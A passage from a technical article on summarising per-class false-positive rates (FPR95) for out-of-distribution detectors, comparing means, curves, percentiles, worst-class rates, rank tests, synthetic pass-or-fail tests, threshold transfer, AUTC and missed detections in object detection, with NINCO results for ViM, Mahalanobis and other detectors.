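$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)\,dx = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[\text{FPR}_k > x]\,dx = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{FPR}_k$$

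The area consists of 64 strips, one per class. Mahalanobis accepts 84% of the donuts, so their strip is 1/64 high and 0.84 long, and it contributes 1.3 points of the 27.5% mean. If a user gives the classes unequal weights $w_k$, each strip has height $w_k$ and the area is the weighted mean.

The curve is most useful when two detectors have similar means. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, MaxLogit and ViM have means of 41.1% and 41.5%, but their curves have different shapes.

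| FPR at most | MaxLogit, share of classes | ViM, share of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 75% | 66% |
| 80% | 91% | 83% |

ViM's curve is higher on the left and MaxLogit's is higher on the right, and they cross between 40% and 50%. The area between the curves is about 2.5 points in ViM's favour below 50% and about 2.9 points in MaxLogit's favour above 50%. The difference between these areas is the 0.4-point gap between the means. A user who considers a class handled only if its rate is below 20% would choose ViM, while someone who mainly wants to avoid near-total failures would choose MaxLogit, which has six classes above 80% compared with ViM's eleven.

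The full curve is less misleading than a single point, because the difference between two detectors can look large at one limit and negligible at another. On the ViT, four of the five detectors have between 45 and 47 classes at or below 50%, so MaxLogit looks almost as good as Mahalanobis at that limit. At a limit of 10%, Mahalanobis has twice as many classes as MaxLogit.

### The median, high percentiles and the worst class

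The median is the rate at which the curve reaches 50%. For Mahalanobis it is 14.8%, about half the mean, and it describes a typical class better. But a median on its own is a poor choice for a safety claim, because it does not reflect how bad the hard classes are. If Mahalanobis accepted every image in its 31 hardest classes, its mean would rise from 27.5% to 51% and its median would still be 14.8%.

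High percentiles describe the hard classes. ViM has a lower 90th percentile than Mahalanobis (77.4% against 79.0%), although its mean is five points higher. The 1.6-point gap is small enough that a few classes could reverse it. All five detectors do badly on their hardest classes, and their 90th percentiles differ by only 13 points, compared with up to 24 points for their means.

The worst-class rate distinguishes the detectors even less, ranging from 93% to 100%. The worst class is the tree-kangaroo for ViM and the fur seal for the other four. ViM's worst rate is 4.8 points lower than Mahalanobis's, but this advantage disappears when the rates are averaged over each detector's six worst classes, which gives 86.1% for Mahalanobis and 86.7% for ViM. The worst rate is also noisy, and chance tends to inflate it, as the previous section explained. Adding classes to a benchmark can raise the worst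 rate but never lower it, so a detector tested on 500 classes will usually have a higher worst rate than the same detector tested on 20.

### Wins and average ranks

Counting the classes on which one method beats another shows how broad an improvement is. Bitterwolf and colleagues regard consistent gains on most classes as strong evidence that a method is really better and not merely fitted to a few test sets. A mean cannot provide this evidence, because a large gain on a few classes can produce the same mean as a small gain on all of them.

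However, counting wins ignores their size. ViM beats Mahalanobis on fire extinguishers by accepting one image of 106 instead of two. It also wins on glasses of milk, with a false-positive rate of 46% against 82% for Mahalanobis.

Similar detectors also split wins. In the table, Mahalanobis wins 17 classes outright and relative Mahalanobis wins 15. Without relative Mahalanobis in the comparison, Mahalanobis would win 34. An author could therefore make a rival detector look weaker by including a close variant of it.

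Average ranks reduce this problem because a method still gets credit for coming second. They became popular in machine learning through a procedure that Demšar published in 2006 for comparing classifiers over many datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) explains that datasets vary in difficulty, and that ranking puts them on a common scale without assuming that the results are normally distributed. This argument is weaker for FPR95 than for some other measures, because every class already has a rate between 0% and 100% with the same meaning.

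The procedure has two steps, which *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes. The Friedman test first checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares every pair. With $m$ detectors and $K$ classes, two average ranks differ significantly at the 5% level if the gap is at least

$$q_m\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6K}}$$

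where $q_5 = 2.728$ for five detectors. For the 64 classes of NINCO this is 0.76. The gap of 0.83 between Mahalanobis and ViM is therefore significant, and the gap of 0.48 between Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis is not. Yet the 3.7-point difference between the means of the latter two is about three times its standard error. The rank test is more cautious partly because it allows for ten comparisons at once and partly because it ignores the sizes of the differences. Both calculations treat the classes as a random sample, which they are not.

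*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) raises a more serious objection. In a comparison of seven classifiers on 54 datasets, whether two classifiers differed significantly depended on which others were in the pool. NINCO provides a simpler example. When only MaxLogit and ViM are ranked on the ConvNeXt, ViM has the better average rank, 1.45 against 1.55. Adding MSP reverses the order, to 1.80 for MaxLogit and 1.88 for ViM, although neither detector's results have changed. MSP falls between the two more often on classes where MaxLogit leads, which moves ViM from second to third on those classes.

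For this kind of comparison, *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) replaces the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences between two methods by size, and applies the Holm correction for the number of tests. The uncorrected comparison of two detectors then depends only on their own results, although the correction depends on the number of pairs tested.

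### Separate means for groups of classes

Reporting separate means for near-OOD and far-OOD classes keeps easy test sets from lowering the mean for hard ones. But classes within a group can still vary widely, as they do in NINCO, where all of them count as near-OOD.

Grouping by subject can be more informative than grouping by distance. NINCO has 37 classes of living things and 27 of dishes, objects and scenes. The table gives the mean FPR for each group on the ViT.

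| Mean FPR, % | Living things (37) | Everything else (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 24.6 | 31.4 |
| ViM | 34.4 | 30.2 |

Mahalanobis's lead over ViM comes entirely from the living things, and ViM is slightly better on everything else. Mahalanobis's better overall mean is therefore no reason to choose it for an app that identifies household objects.

The author should choose the groups before seeing the results, so that the grouping cannot favour one method.

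### Pass-or-fail tests

Some mistakes are so basic that their average rate matters little. Bitterwolf and colleagues supply 17 kinds of synthetic image, with 400 images of each, that any good detector should reject. They include several kinds of noise, photographs with shuffled pixels, coloured stripes, blurred blobs and images of a single colour. Each kind is a separate test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than a chosen share of the images, and they suggest a limit of 10%. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests beside the mean, and say that a strong detector should fail none.

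On the pretrained ViT, ViM has a low mean false-positive rate of 32.6%, but it fails two tests because it accepts every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones as in-distribution. MSP has a higher mean, 51.9%, but fails no tests. Mahalanobis also passes every test and has the lowest mean, so a user of this ViT does not have to choose between a low mean and passing every test.

This trade-off is common with other classifiers. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis is one of the few methods that beat MSP's mean on natural images with most classifiers, so someone who looked only at the means could easily choose it and miss the failed tests. The two detectors based on cosine similarity fail several tests on only seven classifiers each.

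Passing the tests is weak evidence that a detector works well on natural images. One version of CLIP, used without further training on ImageNet, passes all 17 tests with a cosine-based score, but its mean FPR on NINCO is 67.1%.

The count also does not show how badly a detector fails a test. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, MSP accepts 13.5% of the images with horizontal stripes, which counts as one failure, just as accepting 100% would. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so a detector will usually accept all of them or none. Several tests also overlap, so a detector that cannot handle plain colours may fail three or four of them because of that one weakness. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the overlapping tests because detectors do not always perform similarly on them. ViM on the ConvNeXt, for example, accepts only 0.5% of the images in random plain colours but 100% of the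 black ones.

### Choosing a summary for a particular use

If a user knows roughly which foreign inputs to expect, the right summary is a weighted mean. Suppose a wildlife camera on a coast has a classifier trained on ImageNet, and its foreign inputs are 60% bottlenose dolphins, 30% false killer whales and 10% fur seals. With the per-class rates for the ViT, Mahalanobis has an expected false-positive rate of

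$$0.6 \times 27.0 + 0.3 \times 55.2 + 0.1 \times 97.8 = 42.5\%$$

and ViM has one of 53.7%. Both are much higher than the published means, and the gap between them is 11 points instead of five. ViM does better on fur seals, but with dolphins and whales still in the ratio of two to one, fur seals would have to make up about 40% of the foreign inputs before ViM became the better choice.

If some mistakes are more serious than others, the user can multiply each term in the average by a weight for its severity. This only works if severity can be measured on one scale. When a mistake is unacceptable, a limit on the false-positive rate for that class is easier to defend, and easier for an outsider to check, than a large weight in an average.

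The false-positive rate on the worst class is the right summary when a person chooses inputs to get past the detector. Someone who knows the detector's weaknesses will pick out-of-distribution images from that class, and no mix of classes can give a higher overall rate.

Even the worst-class rate understates the risk if someone can try again. At a rate of 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one image gets through. An attacker may also alter the images or use a class that nobody tested.

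A researcher who proposes a new method instead wants to know whether the improvement extends beyond a few classes. The curve and the number of classes on which the method outperforms the closest competing method show this better than the false-positive rate on the worst class does.

All of these choices require the individual rates, which a reader cannot recover from a summary. The *NINCO* code repository by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein includes a results file where users can look up one detector's performance on one class without downloading images or running a model. A reader with such a file can do the wildlife camera calculation in a minute.

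### When the threshold does not carry over

Breaking FPR95 down by class cannot fix its reliance on a threshold set with the ID data available at evaluation. After deployment, that threshold stays fixed while the inputs may change.

Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD scores with mean −2, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold is −1.645 and FPR95 is 36%. If a dirty lens then lowers every score by 0.5, the detector accepts only 87% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs at the old threshold. But FPR95 recomputed on the new images would still be 36%, because recomputing it also lowers the threshold by 0.5. FPR95 stays the same whenever all scores shift by the same amount.

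Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that researchers give the threshold too little attention when evaluating detectors. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a classifier whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as ID and three other datasets as OOD. With a separate threshold for each OOD set, chosen to make the two error rates equal, ODIN accepted 18.5% of the house-number images as ID. With a common threshold set for a TPR of 95%, it accepted 50.9%. Averaged over the three sets, the gap between ODIN and SNGP grew from 3 points to 14, although part of that increase comes from the change in TPR.

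Using ID as the positive class already solves this part of the problem, but it does not make the threshold carry over to new conditions. For this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want detectors to leave a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, so that a slightly wrong threshold does little harm. Their metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), averages the two error rates over all thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more likely ID, it is

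$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^1 P_{\text{ID}}(s<\tau)\,d\tau + \int_0^1 P_{\text{OOD}}(s\ge\tau)\,d\tau\right]$$

Lower is better. The first integral is one minus the average ID score and the second is the average OOD score, so the formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1-(\bar s_{\text{ID}}-\bar s_{\text{OOD}})}{2}$$

AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between the two average scores. It can distinguish detectors that score the same on other metrics. For example, two of the paper's hypothetical detectors both separate ID from OOD perfectly, but one has an AUTC of 5% and the other 43%.

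The simplified formula also shows AUTC's main weakness, which is that rescaling the scores changes the result. If all ID inputs score 0.6 and all OOD inputs score 0.4, AUTC is 40%. If the scores are stretched to 0.9 and 0.1, AUTC falls to 10%, even though a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions in both cases. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. It is a particular problem for Energy and Mahalanobis, whose scores have no natural limits, because AUTC would depend on how the researcher converted them to the range from 0 to 1.

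AUTC can also rank detectors differently from the rate a user cares about. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN accepts 4.3% of the OOD images at a TPR of 95% and SNGP accepts 14.1%, but SNGP has the better AUTC (26.4% against 33.6%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list as limitations that AUTC gives both kinds of error equal weight and that it rewards extreme scores even when a user would prefer scores that reflect real probabilities. They recommend reporting AUTC together with error rates at a fixed threshold, and they leave open whether a wider gap makes detectors more robust in use.

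A more direct check would be to set the threshold on one collection of ID images and apply it unchanged to another, such as images from a different camera. The TPR on the second collection would show how well the threshold transfers, and the false-positive rate for each test class at that threshold would show how the classes differ.

### Objects that the detector never finds

FPR95 leaves out more in object detection, where a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. The model discards boxes with low confidence, and an OOD score then helps decide whether each remaining box shows something unfamiliar. If the model never draws a box around a camel on the road, or discards the box, the camel gets no score and does not count in FPR95.

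In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in the standard benchmark for this task. When trained on driving scenes, Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, drew no box in 59% of the images in one OOD set and 45% in the other. When trained on 20 everyday classes, it drew none in 27% and 36%. Some published FPR95 values are therefore based on only about 40% of the test images.

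A model can improve its false-positive rate by missing more objects. Suppose one model detects 24 of 100 camels, accepts 10 as familiar objects and flags 14 as unknown. Its false-positive rate on the camels is 10/24, or 42%. Another model detects only four, accepts one and flags three, for a rate of 25%. The second model's rate is lower even though it misses 96 camels, 20 more than the first.

Montoya and colleagues add measures that divide by the total number of labelled unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that the system finds and flags as unknown, and the normalised open-set error is the share that it mistakes for a known class. In the camel example, the first model has an unknown recall of 14% and an open-set error of 10%, while the second has 3% and 1%. The second model makes fewer confident mistakes only because it finds so few camels.

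They also removed OOD images that contained known objects, such as people and dining tables, and sorted the test sets by similarity to the training classes. For example, laptops, foxes and zebras count as near when televisions, dogs and horses are known. FPR95 and AUROC were nearly the same for the near and far sets, but the new measures differed. The systems correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets. In the farthest sets, methods that use the outputs, with or without features, identified about 3%, and methods that use only features identified about 9%.

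Object detectors find unfamiliar objects more easily when those objects resemble the training classes, which is the reverse of the pattern in image classification. The detectors also mistook such objects for known classes more often, as image classifiers do. Some of the difference between the furthest sets and the others could come from the training data rather than from distance, because the furthest sets were used with models trained on driving scenes and the others with models trained on everyday objects.

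Montoya and colleagues keep FPR95 alongside their own measures, which require a label for every unknown object. Real datasets leave many objects unlabelled, and if a system correctly flags one of these, the detection does not count towards unknown recall. FPR95 does not require such labels, so the two kinds of measure cover different mistakes.

### The case for keeping the mean

The mean FPR has several advantages over the alternatives. It uses the rate of every class and reflects how much detectors differ on each one, while the median and the worst-class rate depend mostly on one or two classes. Unlike wins and ranks, it does not change when an author adds another detector to the comparison. It needs no limit or percentile that an author could choose to favor a method. Its sampling error is small for a fixed set of classes.

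When in-distribution data is the positive class, the mean false-positive rate is also the error rate of a single detector on an equal mix of the test classes. If each paper replaced the mean with whichever summary suited its results, readers could no longer compare results across papers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution over classes and the individual results alongside the mean. This takes little space. For ViM on the ViT, a results table could give the mean of 32.6%, the 90th percentile of 77.4% and the two failed synthetic tests, white and grey, with the curve in a figure and the 64 rates in a file. Someone choosing between ViM and Mahalanobis would then know, before installing a camera, that ViM fails on white images.
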